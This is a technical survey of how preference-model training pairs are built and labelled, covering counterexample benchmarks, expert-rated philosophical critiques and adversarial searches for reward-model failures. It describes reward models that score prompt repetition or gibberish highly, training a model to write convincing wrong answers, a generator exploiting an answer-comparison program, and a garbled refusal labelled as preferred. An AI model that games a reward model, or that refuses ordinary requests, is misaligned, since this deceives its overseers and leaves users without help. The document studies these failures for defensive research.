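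### Textbook counterexamples

Contest programs and weakened theorems cover a narrow range of claims. Textbooks address the misconceptions that mathematicians think worth correcting, but their counterexamples are written in prose. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) presents CounterMATH, a benchmark that draws on Chinese textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis.

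Three hired annotators extracted 1,274 statements, each with a rationale, usually an example or counterexample. Members of the research team with degrees in applied mathematics corrected these, removed unclear ones and labelled each of the remaining 1,216 statements true or false by hand. GPT-4o translated them from Chinese, and the team checked the English.

A model taking the test has to decide whether each statement is true. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest macro-F1, 60.1, and the best model with public weights, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, got 41.8. GPT-4o also compared the examples in each answer with the one in the textbook, and 39.8% of o1-preview's matched under the strict criterion. But a mismatch isn't enough to label an answer "rejected", because a counterexample that isn't in the textbook may also work.

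Li, Kuang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math on 1,025 proofs that GPT-4o had selected from more than 30,000. Its macro-F1 on CounterMATH rose only from 38.3 to 39.7, while its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 80.5% to 87.9%. The selected proofs also included proofs by contradiction and arguments from special cases, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of counterexamples. The training taught the model to write such arguments, and nobody tested whether it could rank them.

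The simplest ranked pair from this material would pair the textbook's rationale with a model's answer that gives the wrong verdict. The answer would need no further check, because the verdict alone makes it wrong. But the two responses would differ in verdict, author and style, so a preference model could rank them without evaluating the example.

Building closer pairs requires checking each example, and *Learning to Disprove* shows how much of this a machine can do. The paper uses an automatic translator to turn CounterMATH into 1,058 Lean problems. Its trained system solved 222 on the first attempt and 302 within nine, compared with 127 and 224 for the strongest existing system. More than two thirds of the problems still had no verified counterexample. Some of the 302 solved problems may also be mistranslations, since the paper acknowledges inaccuracies in the benchmark.

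### Making the wrong response plausible

Changing a digit or two in a correct counterexample easily produces close pairs, but the errors are all of one type. Real responses also fail because of a wrong definition or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. Sampling wrong answers from a model gives more varied errors, but many are easy to spot.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model specifically to write wrong answers that look right. They worked with mathematics problems that have one known answer, not with counterexamples. They first trained a preference model on correct and incorrect solutions. Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with the usual reward reversed:

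$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{rm}} + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}} & \text{well formed, wrong answer} \\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}} & \text{well formed, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{badly formed} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the preference model's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $r_{\text{cot}}$ is a judge's rating, on the same scale, of whether the reasoning is relevant, supports its conclusion, follows the instructions and reads well. Their weights are $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$. If both weights were 0.5, a well-formed wrong answer would earn between 1 and 2 points and a right one at most 0.5, so training would most reward convincing wrong answers.

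The penalty in the last row discourages the model from exploiting the program that compares answers, which would count a response as wrong if the final answer were missing or the layout garbled. To be well formed, a response must have a separate reasoning part followed by a boxed answer, and a judge must find actual mathematical work in it.

In one example, the preference model scored the correct solution 3.21, an ordinary wrong solution −3.13, and a wrong solution from the specially trained model 3.34. The correct solution and the specially trained model's wrong one therefore form a deliberately produced misranked pair. A language model classified the errors in the ordinary wrong answers mostly as faulty reasoning or false premises, and those in the specially trained model's answers more often as a wrong fact, theorem or definition inside a coherent argument.

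Di and colleagues used these answers as rejected responses in DPO on three chatbots that had already been through reinforcement learning. The average of the seven published benchmark scores rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points, well below the 2.03% that the paper's abstract reports. The advantage over DPO on ordinary wrong answers was 0.9 to 5.0 points. Plausible errors seem to be better training material than obvious ones, at least for chatbots that solve problems. Di and colleagues didn't train a preference model on these answers.

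In another test, Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that the supposedly wrong answer be wrong, so some of these answers were right. The original Qwen2.5-7B chatbot, trained on this data, averaged 27.0 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.5 when they kept the requirement and 33.3 without this training. Labeling a working counterexample "rejected" would be the same kind of mistake, which is a good reason to require proof that a rejected case fails.

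To adapt the method to counterexamples, a developer would use the checker instead of comparing final answers. The model would earn the high reward only when the checker proves that its case doesn't refute the claim. Di and colleagues took the correct answers from the chatbot and the wrong ones from the specially trained model, so writing style may reveal the label. The developer would need to remove that cue, and taking both responses from the same model would do so.

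### True and false claims in equal measure

The five steps alone produce a training set in which every claim is false, so a preference model can learn simply to favour attacks over defences. As with length, the bonus it learns depends on the log-odds of the labels. If a fraction $q$ of the claims are false and the model ignores everything else, it gives attacks a bonus of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 2.2 points with 90% false claims and zero with 50%. With only false claims, the loss keeps falling as the bonus grows.

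CounterMATH has the opposite problem, because nearly all the statements in its source textbooks are true and the team reversed fewer than 5% to add variety. Pairs built directly from it would teach a preference model to prefer responses that agree with the claim. Reversing more statements is often simple. For example, the function $|x|$ proves the statement "Some continuous function is not differentiable everywhere" and refutes the reversed version, "Every continuous function is differentiable everywhere."

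Deleting a condition from a theorem gives a neater form of balance, because the true original and the false version differ only in that condition. In the sequence problem, the same two responses can be used for both claims. One attacks the claim with the sequence in which $x(13) = 420$ and $x(14) = 523$. The other defends the claim on the grounds that $x(14) = x(13) + 103$, so $x(14)$ could be 523 only if $x(13)$ were 420, "which the conditions rule out".

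| Claim | Attack | Defence | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition $x(13) \ne 420$ | Spurious, because its $x(13)$ is 420 | Sound | Defence |
| Without that condition | Works | Fails, because nothing rules out 420 | Attack |

The label changes even though both responses stay the same, as with the prime formula restricted to values up to 39. A preference model has to relate the responses to the prompt to rank both pairs correctly.

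A model could still do well on these two pairs by judging the claim and ignoring the details of the response. If it recognises that a claim is false, it can favour any attack, including a spurious one. The full design therefore crosses true and false claims with good and bad responses on each side:

| Claim | Chosen | Rejected | Shortcut that fails on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Working counterexample | Defence | Always prefer the defence |
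| True | Sound defence | Spurious counterexample | Always prefer the attack |
| False | Working counterexample | Spurious counterexample | Look only at the verdict |
| True | Sound defence | Flawed defence | Look only at the verdict |

The first two rows need equal numbers of pairs. In a flawed defence of the original theorem, the writer might try a few values of $x(13)$, find that none gives 523, and conclude that no value does. The verdict is correct, but a few cases can't prove a general claim.

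A claim's length or style can also reveal whether it is true. If every false claim is a theorem with a condition missing, false claims will tend to be shorter than true ones, and a preference model could learn to favour attacks when the prompt is short. The theorems that remain true after losing a redundant condition would help, since they have been shortened in the same way. REFUTE has a similar weakness. To turn its claims into true ones, a developer would do better to repair the incorrect program with as few changes as possible than to replace it with the official solution, which may be tidier than code written during a contest.

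### What the checker cannot certify

A checker works on a formal statement, while the preference model is given a claim in ordinary language, and Lean does not guarantee that the two match. *Learning to Disprove* contained such a mismatch until a correction in October 2026. A counterexample in the sequence problem needs $x(14) = 523$, but the formal version required $x(14) \neq 523$. The paper presented a response with $x(14) = 0$ as correct. Lean would accept a valid proof that this sequence satisfies the formal statement, but the sequence is consistent with the claim it was meant to refute.

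Automatic translation produces many more of these mismatches. In another test, the same researchers took 3,000 formal translations of theorems known to be correct, and their system found verified counterexamples to 313 of them within nine attempts. A correct theorem has no counterexamples, so each of the 313 points to a translation error. The proportion doesn't apply to translation in general, because the test included only translations that had seemed unprovable. But a developer who automatically translated textbook claims and kept those with verified counterexamples would be selecting for mistranslations.

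For programs, the formal statement consists of the official solution and the script that checks inputs. If the script omits one of the problem's constraints, the checker approves inputs that the program never had to handle. People need to compare at least a sample of claims with their formal versions. For theorems with a deleted condition, this is easier if the original wording is reliable, because the reader only has to confirm that the same condition was deleted from both versions.

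The checker also doesn't verify the explanation. It can confirm that the sequence with 420 and 523 refutes the weakened claim, but the response may derive 523 from an incorrect sum. The critic that found a failing input but misreported the program's output made the same kind of mistake. If the label depends only on whether the counterexample works, such a response is labeled as chosen, and the preference model learns to reward the faulty explanation along with the working counterexample.

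One solution is to generate the explanation from a template filled with values that the checker has confirmed. This removes the errors, but it makes all the responses sound alike, and the preference model may then perform poorly on ordinary prose. Another is to keep the explanations in free prose and have experts read them, which makes the labels more expensive. A flawed defence of a true claim always needs either a template or an expert reader, because its verdict is right and only the argument is flawed.

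## Building and labelling pairs where only experts can judge

When a claim concerns a concept, a value or a philosophical thesis, someone who knows the subject has to read the responses and judge them. Although proof software can confirm that 1681 is composite, no program can establish whether make-believe without rules is a game. The closest published example is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, in which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) present expert ratings of 951 critiques of 442 written positions. They later named the collection LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation).

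In LMCA, a position is a text that states or argues for something, and a critique tries to refute it. Some critiques use a counterexample, while others point to a gap in the reasoning or a competing value. The published scores don't separate these types of critique, so LMCA is good evidence about how experts can label such material but only indirect evidence about how well models rank counterexamples.

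### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA covers what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions. These have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by argument. Nobody can check whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, so labelling that claim "true" or "false" would only record the labeller's opinion. Cooper and colleagues instead label the arguments about the claim.

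In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob can reply with a trolley problem, in which people's moral judgement of an action seems to depend on more than its consequences, or he can object that the theory has problems when the amount of well-being is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that both objections are sensible, that the trolley problem challenges a more central part of the theory, and that the point about infinity is harder to dispute. They can also agree that infinity hardly matters if Alice limited her proposal to finite cases, just as $n = -41$ is no objection to the prime formula once the claim excludes that value.

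In support, Cooper and colleagues note that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important. They acknowledge that raters can't avoid taking a side if a position rests entirely on a contested view, such as the existence of God, and the critique simply denies that view.

### Where the critiques came from

Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote most of the text for another 68. The rest came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, other datasets and the researchers themselves. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

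Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated a large number, had their best judges rate them all, and picked critiques those judges disagreed on. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, including some that didn't deserve the high rating. People made the final selection. This selection process makes LMCA harder for judges than a random sample of critiques, so error rates on it don't apply to ordinary text.

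Raters did not see who or what had written a critique, although some early ratings predate that rule and a language model's style is often obvious anyway. A short critique of a short position took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. An earlier announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, mentions ratings that took more than 30 minutes. At ten minutes each, the 1,458 ratings in the 2025 version would take 243 hours.

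### Seven ratings for each critique

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the rater assesses | Meaning of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | It would collapse |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true | Every statement is true |
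| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down the meaning | The meaning is precise |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | None of it contributes |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one objection | It does |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

The overall score starts as strength multiplied by centrality, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation inside a muddled critique full of errors might get only 0.5.

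The rubric has rules for several cases that come up when labelling counterexample pairs, including a working counterexample with a partly false explanation. For example, the critic correctly observed that a program failed for $n = 0$ but gave the wrong printed value. A false statement lowers correctness, but not strength if the rest of the critique is enough to refute the claim. Such a critique would lose some of its overall score but still beat a spurious counterexample.

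Vague objections score badly. A critique should generally get zero if it says only that the position doesn't justify its claims, or that a policy "could have other downsides" without naming any. The warning that patterns in small numbers often break down later is also vague, so it would probably score far below the counterexample $n = 40$.

When a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Counterexamples that exploit loose wording, like some of those that models proposed for the conjectures in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, would therefore lose much of their value. Raters also lower the critique's strength rating somewhat if a small and obvious change to the position would avoid it. In mathematics, by contrast, a counterexample refutes a claim completely even if the claim is easy to repair.

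One example in the rubric is a counterexample to a claim that the position doesn't make. The position is that perfect memory makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. The critique is that perfect memory doesn't *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, with a harmless agent that remembers a lot as the counterexample. This agent would refute the claim that every agent with perfect memory is dangerous, so the critique gets a fairly high strength. But the position is only that such agents may be dangerous, so the critique's centrality is very low.

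### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

The product of the two scores estimates how much a critique should reduce a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose the argument in a position is that $Z$ follows from either $X$ or $Y$, each of which has an independent 50% chance of being true. The probability of $Z$ is then 75%. Without $X$ it would be 50%, a third lower, so an attack on $X$ has a centrality of 1/3.

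If a critique is only half successful against $X$, its strength is 0.5 and the probability of $X$ falls from 50% to 25%. The probability of $Z$ becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.5) = 0.625$$

This is one sixth lower than 0.75, and one sixth is exactly 1/3 × 1/2.

Raters often can't tell how to divide the credit between the two scores. One position in LMCA recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. One of the several advantages it lists is that voters can express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. A critique gives a counterexample in which Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A.

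Raters will consider the target well refuted but less central if they take it to be the sentence about honest voting, and more central but less thoroughly refuted if they take it to be a broader point about expressiveness. Four raters gave these scores.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
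| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden differ by 0.27 on strength and 0.16 on centrality, but strength multiplied by centrality is almost the same for both. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only this product when they measure agreement.

The raters gave the critique correctness scores of 0.96 or more, so they evidently accepted what it says about Alice. Its overall score is still only about 0.3, because the position has other advantages even if the critique is right. A preference model trained on these ratings would learn to give lower scores to valid counterexamples that undermine only part of a position. That is sensible for essays, but one-sentence claims would be better for a dataset meant to teach whether a counterexample works.

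### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

The clearest counterexample in the published items concerns the is-ought gap, the thesis that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a moral conclusion. The position offers this argument as a case against it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

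The argument is valid, and its conclusion is moral. According to the position, both premises are descriptive, since one is that a person holds a certain belief and the other is that her beliefs are true. If so, the argument is a counterexample to the thesis.

Two of the critiques open with nearly the same statement, that the argument is valid but does not bridge the gap. They differ on which premise is wrong.

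| | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | The premise already contains an "ought" | The premise makes a claim about what people ought to do |
| Strength, from three experts | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall, from three experts | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Length | 28 words | about 95 words |

The word "ought" appears in premise 1, but only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept that report. Premise 2, however, is that all her beliefs are true, including her moral ones. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The argument therefore has a moral premise, so the thesis doesn't cover it, just as the claim about mammals doesn't cover the crocodile.

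Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, gave the critique of premise 1 an overall score of 0.9. It acknowledged that the premise describes a belief, but then wrote that it "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues call this one of the model's largest mistakes in the dataset and a fairly typical one, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

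Opus gave the bad critique a score of 0.9, but the paper doesn't report its score for the good one, so the 0.9 alone doesn't show that Opus misranked the two. If it gave the good critique 0.95, for example, it ranked them correctly.

As a training pair, these critiques resemble the sound and flawed defences of a true claim, because they reach the same verdict by different reasoning. The better critique is also longer, so a preference model that rewarded length would rank them correctly for the wrong reason. Experts can give these ratings without accepting the is-ought gap, which philosophers still dispute. They need only agree that this argument fails to refute it.

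### From ratings to pairs

Any two critiques of the same position with different overall ratings form a pair. The position is the prompt, and the critique with the higher rating is the chosen response. A position with $n$ critiques gives up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten critiques can produce 45. But in 2025, 163 of the 442 positions had only one critique and so gave no pairs, and many others had only bad critiques.

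The alternative is to ask experts which of two responses is better, as Salinas et al. (2026) did with law professors. They argue that such rankings work better than rubrics where quality is hard to define. Experts also don't have to use a scale consistently. But direct comparison needs a separate judgement for each pair, and it doesn't record whether the expert chose a response for its argument or its prose. The separate scores in LMCA at least partly record the reason.

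Ratings also show how large the difference is, and Cooper and colleagues use this in their weighted pairwise ranking error. Let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be the human ratings of two critiques of one position, with $r_i > r_j$, and let $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$ be the model's ratings. The loss on the pair is

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ r_i - r_j & \hat r_i < \hat r_j \end{cases}$$

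The losses are averaged over all the pairs for each position, and then over positions, so a position with two critiques counts as much as one with ten.

Suppose experts rate three critiques A, B and C at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model rates them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Human gap | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Right | 0 |
| B and C | 0.3 | Right | 0 |

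The model gets one pair in three wrong, so its ranking accuracy is 67%. Its weighted error is 0.5 / 3 = 0.167. If it had misranked only B and C, its accuracy would be the same but its weighted error would be 0.1.

Reversing every pair in this example would give a weighted error of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.533, and random scores would average half of that, 0.267. An error of 0.167 is therefore better than random here, but it doesn't mean that the model is wrong 16.7% of the time. The same error would be poor on a position whose critiques all had similar ratings, because random scores would also have a low error there.

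The weighting is based on the idea that a narrow human preference is less important and more likely to be noise. Cooper and colleagues give the example of two ratings, 0.45 and 0.43, where the penalty for reversing them is only 0.02. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for training a preference model would treat that pair the same as one rated 1.00 and 0.00. A developer could weight the training loss by the gap or drop pairs below some minimum gap.

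### Scores in 2025 and since

In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues published weighted errors (lower is better) for about 40 models used as judges on 856 pairs from 255 positions.

| Judge | Weighted error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | ±0.016 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | ±0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | ±0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | ±0.017 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | ±0.024 |
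| Random scores | 0.173 | ±0.016 |

Random scores get about half the maximum loss, so reversing every pair would give a loss of roughly 0.35. GPT-5's loss was therefore about 23% of the maximum. The model may have misranked more than 23% of the pairs if its mistakes were mostly on those with narrow gaps.

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. In ten comparisons between similar models with and without it, the error was lower with extended reasoning in six, higher in three and equal in one, and the differences were mostly small relative to the confidence intervals. Every model's prompt already included an instruction to think step by step, so the comparisons were between less and more written reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill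 doesn't transfer to conceptual questions.

More recent models do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a paper mainly about fine-tuning on these ratings, reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 with written reasoning and 0.065 without it. The test was small and its set of pairs is not specified, so these errors aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. The lower error with written reasoning is some evidence that it can help a strong judge with conceptual arguments.

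Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. The index combines LMCA, which counts for 60%, with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 out of 100. Since the other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, its LMCA score was at least 56. The researchers put the practical maximum for LMCA at about 85, because the human ratings are noisy, and loosely estimated that the best models would start to approach that maximum in about a year.

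These LMCA scores use a different measure, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Correlation compares critiques of different positions, so a model can score higher by recognising the kinds of critique that tend to be bad. The weighted pairwise error is a better guide to how a preference model would rank two responses to the same claim.

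### Agreement before and after discussion

To find out how far experts agree, Cooper and colleagues took a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. The raters first worked without seeing each other's ratings, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because others disagreed.

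The comparison uses a loss that combines the differences on all the dimensions. With $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between two raters' scores, it is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{strength} \times \text{centrality}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

If the human reference score for a critique's clarity is below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, each with a weight of one half, because a rater who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably judge its strength.

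| Ratings compared with the experts' average final rating | Loss |
|---|---|
| Experts' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The experts' ratings started closer to the final average than GPT-5's did and moved closer still. Some of this is automatic, since each expert's own ratings are part of the average. People who talk for eight hours may also converge without becoming more accurate, whatever their instructions. But Emery Cooper's loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077 before any discussion, when she reread the critiques alongside the verdicts of the best judges available. She thought the rereading helped much more than the verdicts did. Careful rereading by one person may therefore remove much of the noise from labels.

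The order of the critiques was more stable than the ratings. The experts' first ratings had weighted pairwise errors of 0.007 to 0.024 when compared with the final average. GPT-5's error was 0.068, but its confidence interval was ±0.07, so the difference is weak evidence that GPT-5 ranks critiques less accurately than the experts. The experts' low errors are encouraging for building pairs, because two experts can disagree about whether a critique deserves 0.6 or 0.8 and still agree that it is better than one rated 0.1.

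Drucker and Mahowald's results were less favourable, with raters agreeing only weakly on whether a counterexample was valid. The two studies used different measures, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is. The LMCA raters also had a long rubric, and most were colleagues on the project. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might produce different results.

### Disagreements that lasted

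Most of the large initial disagreements came from different interpretations of the text or different standards for how detailed a refutation must be. Large differences on correctness often arose because someone had misjudged what proportion of a critique was true, and these were easy to fix. After discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Raters reached this level of agreement even on the strength of a critique whose conclusion some accepted and others rejected, which is the best evidence for rating arguments instead of conclusions.

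Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters read the text differently and found each other's readings implausible.

Another concerned a counterexample to the position that only active interference by others can reduce a person's freedom, so poverty doesn't. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs just after birth. Both live with the same constraint, so according to the critique, it is odd to say that only the first is free to walk. Four experts rated the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall.

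All four experts gave the critique a centrality of 1.00, so they agreed about what it attacks. The person born without legs clearly meets the condition, since nobody interfered. But the experts had different intuitions about whether that person is nevertheless unfree to walk. Reading the critique more closely would not settle this, because the disagreement is about whether $P(x^*)$ is false.

The last disagreement was over whether an objection was already accounted for in the position. The position is that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, with households relocated if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so the objection may add nothing. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

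Vague critiques cause a related problem. A language model sometimes makes a correct point and then adds an example that reflects a misunderstanding of it. Raters disagreed about how much credit the point deserved. In a counterexample pair, a response could name a working case and then explain it in a way that contradicts the claim it was supposed to refute.

Raters also found the middle of the scale less precise than its ends. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes differed by up to 0.3 on strength and could find no concrete reason. Differences near the ends, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had a clear cause. The weighted error still counts a gap of 0.2 in the middle more than twice as heavily as a gap of 0.09 near the bottom, although the smaller gap may be more reliable.

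### Authorship and length as clues

Cooper and colleagues warn that the good and bad critiques in LMCA differ in ways unrelated to argument. Critiques by language models are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers themselves are almost always strong. The researchers suspect that a model could score well by using these differences. A preference model trained on pairs from the dataset could learn to favour long critiques in the researchers' style, just as models trained on ordinary preference data learn to favour lists.

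Judges without this training tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, one test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before fine-tuning, the language model Qwen 3.6-27B gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. It may have been responding to fluent, confident prose. The high scores may also be due to how the critiques were chosen, since some were deliberately included because judges had overrated them.

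Training could replace one bias with the other. A preference model that learned to penalize a language model's style would score better on LMCA, but that would not help it rank two responses from the same chatbot. Pairing critiques of similar length by the same kind of author would remove most of this stylistic cue. It would also leave fewer pairs, and the dataset already has too few positions with both good and bad critiques.

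### What a label means when experts differ

For most critiques in LMCA, the label is one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and the other five raters contributed 512 ratings. Because 222 of those went to the 52 critiques in the agreement test, at least 609 critiques have only one rater. A preference model trained on them would learn to predict how Cooper applies the rubric. That is reasonable where other experts would agree with her, and the agreement test suggests they usually would.

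When experts rate a critique differently, its label depends on how the developer combines their scores. The critique about freedom, for example, received ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Suppose all four experts gave another critique of the same position 0.65. A majority vote would make the critique about freedom the chosen response, because three of the four experts prefer it. Averaging would make it the rejected one, because its mean rating is only 0.63. Neither label is a mistake, since the vote counts only how many experts prefer each critique, while the average also reflects how far apart each expert's ratings are.

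A developer could instead use the split itself as the label. If a fraction $q$ of the experts prefer one response and $d$ is its score minus the other's, the loss becomes

$$L = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1 - q)\log\left(1 - \sigma(d)\right)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$. If three of the four experts agree, the best score gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, and training stops widening the gap once it reaches that value. The Bradley–Terry model suits this case better than it suits the prime formula. With four experts, though, $q$ moves from 0.75 to 0.5 or 1 if one of them changes their mind, so the target is uncertain.

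A simpler option is to drop disputed pairs. LMCA records ratings from before and after discussion, so a developer could keep only the pairs that every rater put in the same order both times. The remaining labels would be more reliable, but many counterexamples that depend on intuition would be lost, such as the one about the person born without legs. A preference model trained on the remaining pairs would still score such cases, but without any training on how experts disagree about them.

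## Finding the pairs a given preference model misranks

Expert labels are too expensive to spend on pairs that a preference model already ranks correctly. If the model misranks one pair in twenty, a developer has to label 20,000 pairs to find 1,000 misranked ones. Training on the other 19,000 also tends to improve the model less, because its prediction errors on them are smaller.

Ordinary preference data may also lack whole types of error. They contain the mistakes that annotators and chatbots happened to make, but a preference model can fail on responses that hardly anyone would write. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B could give high scores to responses that just repeat the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave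 them to text without punctuation. Responses that one Nemotron model wrongly scored highly didn't get high scores from the other, so no single list of known weaknesses would cover both.

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features in advance and added pairs to correct them. A search for failure examples uses one preference model's scores to find responses that the model gets wrong, so it doesn't require choosing features in advance.

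### REFORM

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe a search called REFORM. It starts from an existing training pair with prompt $x$, chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, and generates a new response that has to meet two requirements. The response must clearly belong to the good or the bad class, and the preference model must score it wrongly. A new good response $y_c'$ or a new bad response $y_r'$ is a failure example if

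$$R(x, y_c') < R(x, y_r) \qquad \text{or} \qquad R(x, y_c) < R(x, y_r')$$

The choice of chatbots is meant to satisfy the first requirement. One trained on the preference data writes the good responses, and one trained on the same data with the labels reversed writes the bad ones.

To satisfy the second, the preference model's scores guide the writing. At each step, the method takes the chatbot's five most probable next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and has the preference model score the five partial responses. For a good response, it picks the token $t$ that minimises

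$$R(x, [y, t]) - \alpha \log \pi(t)$$

where $y$ is the text so far, $\pi(t)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives the token, and $\alpha$ is the weight on readability. For a bad response, it picks the token that maximises $R(x, [y, t]) + \alpha \log \pi(t)$. The minus sign in the first rule follows a workshop version of Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. An earlier version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang's *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens and is presumably a misprint.

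Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and would bring the partial score to 0.8, while another has a probability of 0.1 and would bring it to 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, their values are 0.87 and 0.53, so the rule picks the second token, which is less likely but gives the lower score. With $\alpha = 0.5$, their values are 1.15 and 1.45, so the rule picks the first token, which is more likely.

Preference models learn from complete responses, so their scores for unfinished text are only approximate. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this because estimating the score of every possible ending would take too long. They also tried ten or more candidate tokens instead of five. This turned up more bad responses that the model overrated, but made the text harder to read.

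### A garbled refusal

In one of their examples, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank.

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Chosen: glitter, dry shampoo or confetti | 3.23 |
| Rejected: dirt, cat litter or vitamin capsules that might cause an allergic reaction | 0.73 |
| Generated: a rambling refusal with several misspellings | −3.56 |

REFORM counts the refusal as good because it is harmless, and pairs it with the cat litter response as the rejected one. In the original pair, the model scored the preferred response 2.50 higher than the rejected one, giving a loss of 0.08. In the new pair, it scores the preferred response 4.29 lower, giving a loss of 4.31. The search has turned a pair the model could learn almost nothing from into one it badly misranks.

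The new label is questionable. Someone who wanted a harmless prank may find a garbled refusal no more useful than a response about cat litter. To test whether generated responses belonged to the intended class, Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini compare their harmfulness with that of the originals. That test doesn't cover overall quality, and no person relabelled the responses before training.

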